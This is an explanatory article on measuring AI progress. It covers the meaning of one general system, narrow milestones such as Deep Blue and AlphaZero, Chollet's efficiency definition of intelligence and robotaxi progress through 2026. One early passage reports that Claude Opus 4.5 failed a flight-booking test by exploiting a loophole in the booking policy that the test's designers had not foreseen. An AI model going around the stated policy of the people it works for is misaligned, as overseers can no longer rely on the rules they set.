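# One system doing many tasks, and single-task milestones, as measures of AI progress

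## What counts as one system doing several tasks

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to build machines that do things for which people need intelligence. Since the 1950s, observers have measured its progress largely by the tasks machines could do, such as beating the world chess champion, driving a car across a city, translating a newspaper or passing an exam. Each achievement shows that a machine can do one task, but not whether the same machine can do others. For most of the field's history, a machine that played chess could not also translate. How well these achievements measure machine intelligence in general depends on what counts as a task, what counts as a system, and what it means to do several tasks "at once". Writers on AI use all of these terms loosely.

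### Tasks and systems

A task is a kind of problem with an agreed way of scoring success, such as driving a given route or translating a text. Agreeing on the scoring can be hard. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a January 2026 guide by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, recommends tasks on which two experts would independently reach the same pass-or-fail verdict. Even careful scoring can go wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking test because it found a loophole in the booking policy that gave the customer a better result than the test's designers had foreseen.

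It is also unclear how narrowly to define a task. In *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025) consider a language model that translates messages on a social media platform. Its use could be described as "social media", as translation, or as predicting the next fragment of a text, and the model looks less general with each narrower description. They call a system general if outside users can ask it to perform a large number of tasks, though they admit that this rule is not fully rigorous. The system's complexity does not matter under this rule, so one with trillions of parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) is specialised if it only recommends content. They prefer this rule to one based on money, such as the one in a leaked document from OpenAI and Microsoft, which tied general intelligence to revenues of hundreds of billions of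 dollars. By that standard, they point out, the investment firm BlackRock's trading software would be far more general than any language model.

A narrow system is built or trained for one task or a small family of tasks, and cannot do others without being rebuilt or retrained. IEEE's overview *Artificial general intelligence* gives translation, protein structure prediction and game play as typical cases. A general system can do many unlike tasks without such changes. A program that plays chess and draughts is less general than one that plays chess and translates, because its two tasks are more alike. Generality is a matter of degree. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel says that no real-world intelligence will ever be totally general, since every real system handles some kinds of problems better than others.

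A milestone is a task that people take as a sign of AI progress when a machine first masters it. Chess is the usual example. "Mastery" needs a threshold, because the same system can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts, which will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75). A first success therefore doesn't show that a system is dependable, as it must be for a task like driving passengers.

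A harness is the software around a model that gives it memory, tools and instructions and controls its inputs and outputs. A language model by itself turns text into more text. If its output contains a command, the harness runs the command, returns the result to the model and starts the next round. Anthropic notes that anyone who tests "an agent" is testing the harness and the model together.

### Three meanings of "at once"

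A claim that one system does several tasks at once may mean that it can do them one after another, that its makers trained it on all of them together, or that it performs them at the same time. A system can have any one of these properties without the others.

A system's task repertoire is the set of tasks it can do one after another without anyone changing it in between. An assistant that translates a letter and then checks a spreadsheet has both tasks in its repertoire. Most claims about general AI rely on this sense of doing several tasks, but a list of milestones leaves it out.

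Joint training means training one system on data from many tasks or sources together, instead of training a separate system for each. This can help even when the product does a single thing. A recommender system, for instance, learns from the preferences of many users to make better suggestions to each one. El-Mhamdi and colleagues connect the practice to Stein's paradox in statistics: with three or more separate sets of data, a method that learns from all of them together can achieve a lower expected error overall than methods that learn from each set alone, whatever the true values are. Joint training can also make a system worse at one task because it was trained on another, which is called negative transfer. A system can do many tasks without joint training, because a firm can put separately trained programs into one package.

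Concurrent tasks are two or more tasks that one running system must perform at the same time, as when a car's computer steers through traffic while translating what a passenger says. The dual-task cost is the share of solo performance that the system loses when it performs the tasks together. If it scores 90 on translation alone and 72 while also driving, the cost on translation is 20%. Ordinary test results don't measure this cost. Software for large tests usually runs many tasks in parallel to save time, but each attempt is a separate run, so a model can pass hundreds of tasks within an hour without performing two in the same run.

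### What "a single system" leaves open

When writers say that one system does many tasks, they claim that something stays the same from task to task. They differ on what stays the same, and often do not specify it.

One system may be one set of weights, the numbers a neural network learns in training. An example is Gato, which the company DeepMind presented in May 2022. With the same weights, it plays Atari games, captions images, chats, and stacks blocks with a robot arm. Depending on the context, it produces words, button presses or arm movements.

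The system may be the weights together with a harness and tools. Claude Code, which Anthropic describes as a flexible agent harness, lets a model do programming work that it could not do by producing text alone. The choice of tools can decide the result. If a language model plays chess badly but its harness gives it access to a specialised chess program, the combination plays superbly, and it would be a mistake to credit the weights alone.

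The system may be a whole product. A phone assistant might send translation requests to one model and questions about photographs to another, while the user sees a single interface with one name. El-Mhamdi and colleagues observe that vendors now sell both language models and integrated cloud suites, such as Microsoft 365, as "general systems". Such a suite has many functions because many teams each wrote some of them.

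A system may also be a team of agents. For long programming jobs, Anthropic built a planner, a generator and an evaluator that together produced complete applications over sessions of several hours. The agents in such a team can all run on the same weights with different instructions, so a team of three could count as one system or three, depending on whether one counts weights or agents.

The ambiguity is older than neural networks of this size. In *Generality in Artificial Intelligence* (1986), the computer scientist John McCarthy describes programs that applied the same goal-seeking mechanism to all kinds of problems, with a different set of rules for each. These grew into the "expert system shells" of the 1980s. A customer bought a shell, and an engineer filled it with rules about a subject such as infections. The shell was general in that it could be used in many fields, but each filled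 shell was narrow because someone had to write new rules before it could do anything else.

None of the four usages is wrong, and a buyer who only wants the work done may reasonably care only about the product. But a result for a product does not establish the same result for the weights inside it. A claim that one system did several tasks is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what stayed fixed and whether anyone adjusted the harness between tasks. Some definitions add another condition. For example, the forecasting site Metaculus requires a "unified" system in its questions on general AI.

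### Four systems and three tasks

Progress reports lose information when they combine the results of different systems, as this invented example shows. Systems A, B and C are specialists that each score 95 out of 100 on one task and 0 on the other two. System D scores 60 on all three. The best-per-task record, in the bottom row, is the highest score any system has reached on each task.

| | Driving | Chess | Translation | Average |
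|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 95 | 0 | 0 | 31.7 |
| System B | 0 | 95 | 0 | 31.7 |
| System C | 0 | 0 | 95 | 31.7 |
| System D | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Best-per-task record | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 |

No single system in the table scores 95 on driving, chess and translation. The bottom row shows the record on each task, whichever system set it. The specialists average about 32 each, and the best single system averages 60. The average of the records can never be lower than the best single system's average, because the record on each task is at least as high as that system's score. The two averages are equal only if one system holds the record on every task. Otherwise the average of the records overstates what any one system can do, here by 35 points.

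The record can also be misleading about change over time. Suppose the specialists had scored 80 on their own tasks a few years earlier, and D has not changed since.

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Record on each of the three tasks | 80 | 95 |
| Average of each specialist | 26.7 | 31.7 |
| Tasks on which each specialist scores above 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Average of system D | 60 | 60 |

A newspaper could truthfully report that AI had improved by 15 points each at driving, chess and translation, even though no system had become able to do a second task over the same years. Record scores can also miss improvement in a single system. If system D had risen from 20 to 60 on all three tasks while the specialists stayed at 80, the records would not have changed, although D would have gone from poor to passable at all three.

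The averages here give each task equal weight and assume that 60 in chess is worth the same as 60 in driving. Anyone who measures breadth with a number has to justify choices like these. The table also doesn't show that D is the better system to buy. B is better for someone who wants a chess opponent, and a car that scores 60 may not be fit for the road.

The example gets harder if somebody builds a fifth system from the first three, using a small program that passes each request to A, B or C. If the program sorts the requests correctly, the bundle scores 95 on all three tasks, and the bottom row of the table now describes a real product. That product is one system that beats D on every task in the table, unless "system" means a single set of weights, in which case the bundle is still three systems. The bundle may even be better at concurrent tasks, since A can steer on one computer while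 C translates on another, whereas D might do worse at both when it does them together. But the bundle can't do a fourth task, such as summarising a contract, until someone adds a specialist for it. The table doesn't show whether D could do a fourth task, and finding out would require a test on tasks outside the table.

### Where the terms came from

Complaints about narrowness are nearly as old as the field. McCarthy gave his 1971 Turing Award lecture on generality, could not write it up to his satisfaction, and returned to the subject in 1986, when he judged the problem "almost as unsolved as ever". He thought the plainest symptom was that a small addition to the idea of a program often meant rewriting the whole program. He gave the example of MYCIN, a medical program that had many rules for inferring which bacterium was making a patient ill but could not express that bacteria are organisms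 that grow in the body. The General Problem Solver, which Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and colleagues proposed in 1957, was an early attempt at a remedy. It kept the handling of goals and subgoals separate from the subject matter. McCarthy thought it failed as a general solver because it required problems to be expressed as fixed rules for turning one expression into another, and most problems do not take that form.

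The current names are more recent. The physicist Mark Gubrud used "artificial general intelligence", now usually shortened to AGI, in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*. He meant systems that could stand in for a human mind in essentially any industrial or military operation. The term spread through a later suggestion by Shane Legg. Around 2002, Goertzel was editing a book provisionally titled "Real AI" and asked friends for a less controversial name, and Legg proposed the phrase. The inventor and author Ray Kurzweil was already contrasting "strong AI" with "narrow AI". Goertzel disliked "strong", partly because philosophers used it for a thesis about whether machines have minds, and partly because its natural opposite, "weak", seemed an unfair description of a chess computer as good as Deep Blue. "Narrow" remained in use as the opposite of "general".

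The term "AI-complete" began as programmers' slang. The *AI-complete* entry in the Jargon File, a long-running glossary of that slang, applies it to any problem whose solution would presuppose human-level intelligence, such as understanding language or seeing as well as a person does. Calling a single-task milestone AI-complete therefore means claiming that a machine could not reach it and remain narrow. Yampolskiy, in *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy*, tried to define the term exactly. He calls a problem AI-complete if people can solve it and every other problem people can solve can be efficiently converted into it. He argues that the Turing test, in which a machine must converse well enough to pass for human, qualifies because an examiner can put any question into a conversation. Chess does not qualify, because the pieces on a standard board can encode only a limited amount of information.

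## How a narrow system can master a task thought to need general intelligence

In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted, in his book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, that no program devoted only to chess would ever beat every human player. He wrote that a program that could would have general intelligence and be as temperamental as people. It might refuse a game because it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry.

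Like Hofstadter, Allen Newell tied chess to general ability. In 1973 Newell, who had helped to design the General Problem Solver, wrote that chess involves search, perception, memory, planning and several kinds of learning. Chollet (2019) points out in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that this list is correct for people. It was a mistake to assume that a machine would need the same abilities.

Machines have mastered such tasks without general ability in five ways: searching a small formal space, using knowledge that people put in by hand, training on very large amounts of data for the one task, tackling a restricted version of the task, and exploiting features of the test. Many well-known systems combined several. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, relied on search and hand-made knowledge.

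### How Deep Blue chose a move

A program can search a game if it has the exact rules, meaning a way to list the legal moves in any position and to recognise a win. From the position on the board, Deep Blue generated a branching tree of its own possible moves, the opponent's replies to each, its answers to those replies, and so on. No computer can follow the whole tree to the end of the game, so Deep Blue stopped at some depth and scored each position there. It then worked backwards, assuming the reply with the lowest score for Deep Blue at the opponent's turns and choosing the move with the highest score at its own. Finally, it played the available move with the highest resulting score.

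Alpha-beta search, the standard form of this procedure, skips much of the tree. Suppose the program has found that one move leads to an equal position at worst. It turns to a second move, and the first reply it examines wins the program's queen. It can reject the second move without examining the opponent's other replies, because they cannot make that move any better.

The scores came from an evaluation function, a formula that multiplies each feature of a position by a weight and adds up the results. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the formula in Stockfish, a later program with a very similar design. Its features include the pieces on each side, the pawn structure and the safety of the king. If an extra pawn counted for 1 and an exposed king for −0.6, a position with both would score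 0.4. The formula gives misleading scores in the middle of an exchange of pieces, so the program plays out the captures before applying it.

Deep Blue's designers aimed to include every evaluation term in the chess books and further terms for every known weakness of computer players, according to their slides for the Hot Chips conference. The machine had 480 chess chips and examined 200 million positions per second on average, or 36 billion in three minutes, a typical allowance for one tournament move.

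Search can produce excellent moves when the rules are exact, the options are few and the program can score unfinished positions. It stops working when there are too many options. A chess player has about 35 possible moves per turn and a Go player about 250, according to ITPro's *A definitive preview of the AI era*. Looking four turns ahead therefore means considering about 1.5 million sequences in chess and 3.9 billion in Go, and looking eight turns ahead means about 2 trillion and 15 quintillion. Alpha-beta search reduces these totals, but Go's remains far larger.

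Programmers can write expert knowledge into a program, giving it judgement it could not have worked out for itself. This method fails when experts can't write down what they know. *Learning to Play* (2026) reports that no researcher found rules of thumb that worked well enough for Go. Hand-written knowledge is also useful only in its own subject, as it was in the expert systems of the 1980s, so a chess program's terms for king safety don't help it translate text.

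### What the 1997 win showed

After Kasparov won an earlier match in 1996, the computer scientist Ernest Davis wrote in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* that Hofstadter's prediction had already been disproved, since a machine built on "the narrowest possible principles" could beat almost anyone. Deep Blue could only generate a next move of extraordinary quality. It could not answer the question "What is checkmate?" or say whether a bishop on a black square would ever stand on a white one.

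Davis nevertheless thought Hofstadter was right about something deeper. In his view, Kasparov had won because he could step outside the game, work out which positions the machine played badly and steer towards them. That ability lets a reasoner adapt far beyond chess. Deep Blue also changed during the 1997 match, but its engineers made the changes. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips*, reports that the team adjusted the weights for positional features between games. It is hard to know how much those adjustments contributed to the result.

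The win showed that a machine can play chess at the highest level without general intelligence. So a machine's skill at chess is not evidence of general intelligence, even if a person's is. The win also did not show whether general intelligence was close or far off. Chollet goes further, writing that researchers had learned how to build a chess machine, but that neither the machine nor the knowledge behind it carried over to anything except similar board games.

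In *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, a Longreads extract from a 2013 profile by James Somers, Hofstadter later says that Deep Blue plays very good chess, but "so what?" In his view, it explains nothing about how people play, or how Kasparov sees a board. This objection judges a machine by how much it explains human thought. The prediction was about what a program would need in order to win, so the objection doesn't defend it. An engineer could accept everything Hofstadter says about Kasparov and still count the win as a success.

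### AlphaZero: one method, three networks

Go took almost twenty years longer. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. One of its moves was so unusual that its engineers put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000, and Lee called the program creative. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) describes the system as an assembly of fairly standard pieces. Dean, who teaches it to students at Cornell, largely agrees with a DeepMind engineer who called it "really a very, very simple program". Someone judging by the moves alone could easily credit AlphaGo with a much broader ability than it had.

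AlphaGo learned at first from records of human games. Its successor AlphaZero, which Silver and colleagues presented in December 2017, started from the rules alone. It uses a neural network instead of a hand-made formula. The network outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result, between −1 for a loss and +1 for a win. A search uses both outputs to decide which continuations to explore, favouring moves that look promising and that it hasn't tried often.

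To train the network, the program plays both sides of a game and picks every move by this search. Once the rules have determined the result, training moves the network's estimate for each position towards that result, and its move probabilities towards those from the search. If z is the result, v the estimate, π the search's probabilities and p the network's, training reduces (z − v)² − π · log p, plus a penalty on large weights. The program uses the adjusted network to play the next games, and the cycle repeats. Silver and colleagues ran 700,000 training steps with 4,096 positions in each, about 2.9 billion positions in total, and used 5,000 specialised processors to generate the games.

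They then played a 100-game match in each of chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which captured pieces can return to the board.

| Game | Opponent | AlphaZero won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero, after three days' training | 60 | none | 40 |

AlphaZero needed far less search than the programs it played. In chess it examined 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, because its network directed the search to a few promising lines of play.

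AlphaZero used the same algorithm, network design and nearly all the same settings for the three games. Only the amount of random exploration changed, in proportion to the number of legal moves. But Silver and colleagues trained a separate instance for each game, so each set of trained weights mastered only one. *Learning to Play* credits AlphaZero with being the first program to show that a program can be both general and strong. That is a fair description of the method, but its range was limited, since all three games have two players, exact rules, no hidden information and a clear result.

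AlphaZero relied on a very large amount of task-specific data, but it produced the data itself. Starting from the rules, it practiced an enormous amount and developed skill that nobody had to write down. This approach does not work where practice is slow, expensive or dangerous, or where nothing can reliably score the result.

### Restricted tasks and exploitable tests

OpenAI Five, which played the team video game Dota 2, had both enormous practice and an easier task. It trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top human players, but the version it played had 16 characters, while the full game has over 100. Ten players who must all choose different characters can make 8,008 selections from 16, and about 17 trillion from 100. Restricting a task this way gives researchers a problem they can solve, and the system gains real skill at that smaller problem. Reports mislead when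 they omit the restriction and say that a machine has mastered the game. Even in the restricted version, Chollet notes, players well below champion level found ways to beat OpenAI Five reliably within days of its public release.

The questions in a test can also share a feature that its designers didn't intend. A program can score well by relying on that feature, but the score doesn't show how it will do on questions that lack it. Chollet gives the example of image classifiers that rely on surface features such as texture. A program that detects fur can score well on photographs of cats but fail on a drawing of a cat's outline.

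Developers can exploit a test as well. In the 1960s the researcher Thomas Evans wrote ANALOGY, a program that solved geometric puzzles like those in intelligence tests. Chollet objects that the developer of such a program has already solved the puzzles in the abstract and only writes the solution down as code. Human intelligence tests are designed on the assumption that the people taking them have not practised. That assumption fails when developers can see the type of question beforehand, and adding more tasks doesn't help if developers know those tasks too.

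### How skill can be bought

Chollet argues from cases like these that an engineer can raise a system's skill at a known task by building in knowledge or adding training data, and that neither need improve the system's ability to do anything else. He calls this "buying" skill. His extreme case is a lookup table that stores a huge number of situations with the right action for each. Given a new situation, the table finds the most similar stored one and repeats its action. Chollet argues that with unlimited data, such a table could "solve" any video game, although it has almost no ability to deal with anything unfamiliar.

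The argument also explains why people find milestones so persuasive. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, using abilities that would help them learn many other skills. The same inference fails for Deep Blue, because its engineers did the learning. Chollet uses this point to answer the complaint that critics of AI keep moving the goalposts. The writer Pamela McCorduck described a chorus of critics who said "that's not thinking" each time a computer did something new. In Chollet's view, the complaint confuses the intelligence of the people who wrote a program with the program they produced. He accepts that, as a result, no single task, however difficult, can demonstrate intelligence in a machine. Only a test that requires a system to acquire new skills across a broad range of tasks could do so.

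He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill. The definition has five main terms:

- The *scope* is the set of tasks under consideration. Each task has a value, which Chollet admits is a subjective choice.
- *Skill* is the average score that the finished program would get on a task.
- *Priors* are the relevant information that the system has before training starts. Irrelevant knowledge hardly counts.
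- *Experience* is the relevant and new information that the system receives during training. A slow learner that needs the same lesson many times accumulates more experience than a fast one.
- *Generalisation difficulty* is the extent to which the test requires behaviour that training alone did not call for.

For each task, the score is roughly skill times generalisation difficulty, divided by the sum of priors and experience. Chollet averages this score over the tasks in the scope, weighting each by its value. If two systems reach the same skill on equally unfamiliar tasks, the one that needed half as much information in total scores twice as high.

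He measures information by the length of computer programs. Priors, for instance, are the fraction of the shortest adequate solution that the initial system already supplies. Generalisation difficulty is high when the shortest program that fits the training examples needs a lot of rewriting before it can pass the test. In his example with points on a line, the training point −0.75 is labelled "false" and 0.15 is labelled "true". The simplest rule that fits both is "true if above zero". This rule mislabels the test point, −0.1, which should be "true". A longer program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right.

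Chollet's definition separates a learner from the "skill program" it produces. In AlphaZero's case, the learner is the training method and the skill program is the finished chess network. Only the learner can be intelligent in his sense. Deep Blue would score close to zero because its chess ability consisted almost entirely of priors.

One practical weakness is that nobody can calculate these scores exactly, because no general procedure can find the shortest program for a task. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) raises a philosophical doubt about whether the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, though it grants that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence. Chollet doesn't claim to have found the one true definition, and his case against milestones doesn't depend on it. Someone who rejects his definition can still accept that skill at a task known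 in advance is weak evidence of a system's ability at other tasks.

### Moravec's paradox

People have also misread milestones because they chose tasks that are hard for humans. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at draughts or on intelligence tests fairly easily, but that matching a one-year-old's perception and movement remained extremely hard. This is now called Moravec's paradox.

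Moravec attributed this to evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made the human brain so good at both that people hardly notice the effort. Abstract reasoning is recent, and people find it laborious. How hard a task feels therefore reflects how well evolution prepared the brain for it, and is a poor measure of how much computation it takes.

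Some experiments that Chollet cites support this account of what people find difficult. People given a map with a few points quickly find a route through all of them that is close to the shortest, apparently using abilities that evolved for navigation. When experimenters asked for the longest route instead, people did worse than a crude rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. Switching a computer program from one goal to the other can be as simple as reversing a sign. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers also overloads human working memory, but it takes a computer a tiny fraction of a second.

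The paradox does not hold for every task that people find easy. People recognise objects in photographs without effort, and machines became able to do it once researchers had enough labelled pictures and computing power. Some problems, such as finding the prime factors of very large numbers, are hard for both. Human difficulty is therefore a poor guide by itself. Better questions, based on the five routes, are whether the rules are exact, whether a system can easily get a lot of practice, whether there is a way to score the result, and how far real conditions differ from those in training. Most adults can learn to drive, but for driving the answers to several of these questions are unfavourable to machines.

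### What a narrow milestone can still measure

Narrow systems can be very useful. Chollet agrees that skill at a task is the right measure when people want a system to do only that task, exactly as specified.

The method used to reach a milestone can also work on other tasks. In 2019 Chollet knew of no application of AlphaGo or AlphaZero outside board games. Since then, DeepMind has used part of the method in AlphaProof, a system that proves mathematical theorems in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A step in the proof corresponds to a move in Go, the statements still to be proved correspond to the board, and the result of Lean's check on the finished proof corresponds to the win or loss. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), AlphaProof adds an AlphaZero-style value network to an earlier design for proof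 search. Together with a geometry program, AlphaGeometry 2, AlphaProof reached the silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

The transfer took considerable work. A Go program can generate endless practice by playing against itself, but a theorem prover needs problems to prove. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), DeepMind automatically translated mathematical problems into formal language, which gave AlphaProof about 80 million of them. For an especially hard problem, the system creates variants and trains further on that small set alone. It therefore proves the theorem with weights specialised for that problem, rather than the weights it started with.

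Only the method carried over, since a network trained on Go positions can't help prove a theorem. AlphaProof also drew on several years of other research on machine proof, so AlphaZero deserves only part of the credit. DeepMind's chief executive, Hassabis (2026), makes a broader claim in *From games to biology and beyond*, writing that AlphaGo signalled that the techniques for tackling real-world scientific problems were now available. ITPro reports that Google's Gemini models use "some of the techniques" from AlphaGo and its successor. That phrase is too vague to show how much of Gemini comes from the Go systems, whereas AlphaProof's value network is a specific component whose origin can be traced.

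Deep Blue and AlphaGo both beat a leading human player, but the match scores couldn't show which program's method would be useful elsewhere. Much of Deep Blue's strength came from rating positions using terms specific to chess, such as those for kings, pawns and bishops. AlphaGo's successors replaced such terms with a learning procedure that can be used wherever a program can try many actions and check the results.

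## Driving as a milestone

Driving lacks most of the features that made chess easy for machines. Traffic rules are inexact and people bend them, practice on real roads is slow and dangerous, and a trip that ends without a crash may have been safe or just lucky. Yet most adults learn to drive within months, which made driverless cars look close in the 2010s. When the cars didn't arrive on time, some sceptics took this as evidence that human-level AI was distant too. By late 2026 companies were selling hundreds of thousands of driverless rides a week, in selected cities and with people helping remotely.

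### The parts of the task

Driving software repeats four jobs many times a second: it perceives the surroundings, predicts what other road users will do, plans a path, and controls the steering and brakes.

Perception starts with the sensors. Cameras capture colour and the text on signs, but they measure distance only indirectly. A lidar sends out pulses of laser light and times the echoes, so an echo that returns after 200 nanoseconds comes from something 30 metres away. Radar does the same with radio waves, which pass through fog and reveal how fast an object is approaching. Software then turns these signals into a list of cars, cyclists and kerbs. A review cited in *Autonomous Vehicles and Vulnerable Road-Users* found that a full set of sensors could detect pedestrians and cyclists well, but that the software interpreting the signals, or a shortage of processing power, could still limit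 the system's performance.

Prediction is harder to define. A pedestrian at the kerb may wait or step out, so the software gives each possible path a probability. The pedestrian's choice may depend on whether the car slows down. A chess program can safely assume that its opponent will find the best reply, but a driver has to allow for other people's mistakes.

In planning, the software compares possible paths by their risk, legality, comfort and progress. These aims can conflict. For example, a car may have to cross the centre line to pass a double-parked van, or else wait until the van moves. Control, which turns the chosen path into steering and braking, is the best understood of the four jobs.

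*TeraSim* (2025) tested planning separately from perception in a simulation. It gave the planner of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, the true positions of surrounding objects and the true state of the traffic lights. The planner still crashed about once every 240 miles, compared with once every 540,000 miles for an average human driver. This suggests that accurate perception is not enough for safe driving, though commercial planners may be far better and the result depends on how realistic the simulated traffic was.

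Rare events make all four jobs harder. Someone who drives 13,000 miles a year would need about 77 years to encounter an event that happens once in a million miles. Cars run by Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026 (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). They would encounter such an event about 33 times in those three months.

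A crash in May 2026 shows how odd these events can be. Police officers were directing traffic by hand at a junction, and one signalled a Waymo to stop. Cross-traffic then hid the officer, and the junction looked clear. The car moved forward and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction, according to the recall filing described in AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. The car had detected the signal and stopped for it, but it failed to treat the instruction as still in force once the officer was out of view.

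### How companies make driving manageable

No company has built a car that can drive wherever a person can. *Exploring the mechanism of crashes with automated vehicles using statistical modeling approaches* summarises the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) scale, which has six levels for how much of the driving a system does. At Level 2, the car steers and brakes, but a human driver must watch the road and remains responsible. At Level 4, the car needs no human driver as long as it stays within set conditions. At Level 5, those conditions no longer apply.

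Engineers call those conditions the operational design domain: the roads, weather, speeds and other circumstances in which a system is designed to work. A company can widen the domain step by step. Waymo told another state regulator that California's Department of Motor Vehicles had approved a larger domain in November 2025, which included San Diego, Sacramento and a new vehicle model. A company can also shrink the domain quickly. SFist (2026), a San Francisco news site, reported in May that Waymo had suspended all service in four southern cities because of extreme weather and cars driving into floods, and a day later took its cars off freeways in several cities. A human taxi driver in Houston would also have avoided the floods, but would not have needed a company to make that decision.

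The domain restricts the driving task, much as OpenAI Five played a version of Dota 2 with only some of the game's characters. Dota's restrictions made the result less useful as entertainment, but a taxi that serves only one city still provides useful transport there.

Detailed maps remove another part of the problem. Before opening a service in an area, a company such as Waymo records the lanes, kerbs and traffic lights there. The car finds its position by comparing its lidar readings with this map, and can devote more of its processing to whatever the map doesn't contain. Construction is difficult for this method because a row of cones can mark a route that differs from the mapped lanes.

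The companies also train their networks specifically on driving. Recorded traffic is convenient for teaching prediction because each recording shows what happened next, so the software's prediction of what a cyclist will do over the next few seconds can be checked against what the cyclist did. Simulation supplies dangerous situations that a fleet rarely encounters.

When these measures fail, people help remotely. In most services, remote staff advise the driving software but do not drive the car, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. For instance, a worker might confirm that a lane is closed, and the car would then steer around it. Tesla also lets remote operators take over the driving. This matters for deciding what the machine has mastered, because a car that a person is steering remotely isn't driving itself.

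### From desert races to paid rides

Driverless cars have produced impressive demonstrations for almost forty years. The German engineer Ernst Dickmanns announced in 1987 that a vehicle had driven itself at 90 km/h on a motorway near Munich. In his 2019 essay *AGI Has Been Delayed*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks recalls being in the audience for the announcement.

The modern industry grew out of contests run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. In the first, in March 2004, the best vehicle covered little more than 7 miles of a desert course of about 142 miles. Eighteen months later five vehicles finished a 132-mile course, and Stanford University's Stanley won. In 2007 DARPA moved the contest to the streets of a disused air base, where the vehicles had to obey traffic rules among other robots and human drivers. The site had no pedestrians and was closed to ordinary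 traffic, and six vehicles finished. Google hired several of the leading engineers and in 2009 started the project that became Waymo.

This rapid progress encouraged forecasts. Many of the forecasts below come from a 2019 article by the journalist Victor Luckerson, which Brooks quotes, and from a reader's reply to Brooks. Chris Urmson led Google's project before founding Aurora, another driverless-vehicle company.

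| Forecaster | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, 2015 | Teslas would have complete autonomy by 2017 | Tesla's system for private owners still required supervision in 2026 |
| Elon Musk, 2016 | A Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by 2017 | It had not done so by May 2019 |
| Chris Urmson, while at Google | Driverless cars would be so common by 2020 that his son would not need a licence | Waymo's cars drove 65,000 miles without a driver between January 2019 and September 2020 |
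| Elon Musk, 2019 | A million Teslas that needed no attention would be on the road in 2020 | Tesla's first robotaxi rides began in June 2025, with safety monitors aboard |
| Chris Urmson, 2019 | Tens of thousands of driverless vehicles within five years | Waymo's fleet numbered 4,488 in November 2026 |
| Rodney Brooks, 2019 | No Tesla taxis without safety drivers at the end of 2020 | Correct |

Missed predictions continued after robotaxis arrived. Musk told investors in 2025 that Tesla's service would reach half the US population by the end of the year. When the deadline passed, Tesla's robotaxis were operating only in Austin, Texas, with a limited, human-driven version near San Francisco (Jacobs, *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*).

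Extrapolating Waymo's growth was also risky. Its weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, and eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* projected that they would probably pass a million by early 2026 if the rate continued. In September 2026 Waymo was giving about 357,000 rides a week in California, where its cars have driven more than half of their miles. If its rides are divided among the states roughly as its miles are, the national total was about 650,000 a week, still short of a million.

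### Waymo in late 2026

Waymo has by far the best-documented service. In September 2026 it opened to riders in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing its total to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). The fleet figure of 4,488 vehicles comes from a recall of the entire fleet (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

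On its safety page, Waymo counts 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026 and compares its crash rates with a human benchmark:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The benchmark comes from police records of crashes involving ordinary passenger vehicles in the areas where Waymo operates. Waymo leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most. It also raises the injury rate for human drivers, because federal researchers estimate that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. The figures count crashes regardless of fault.

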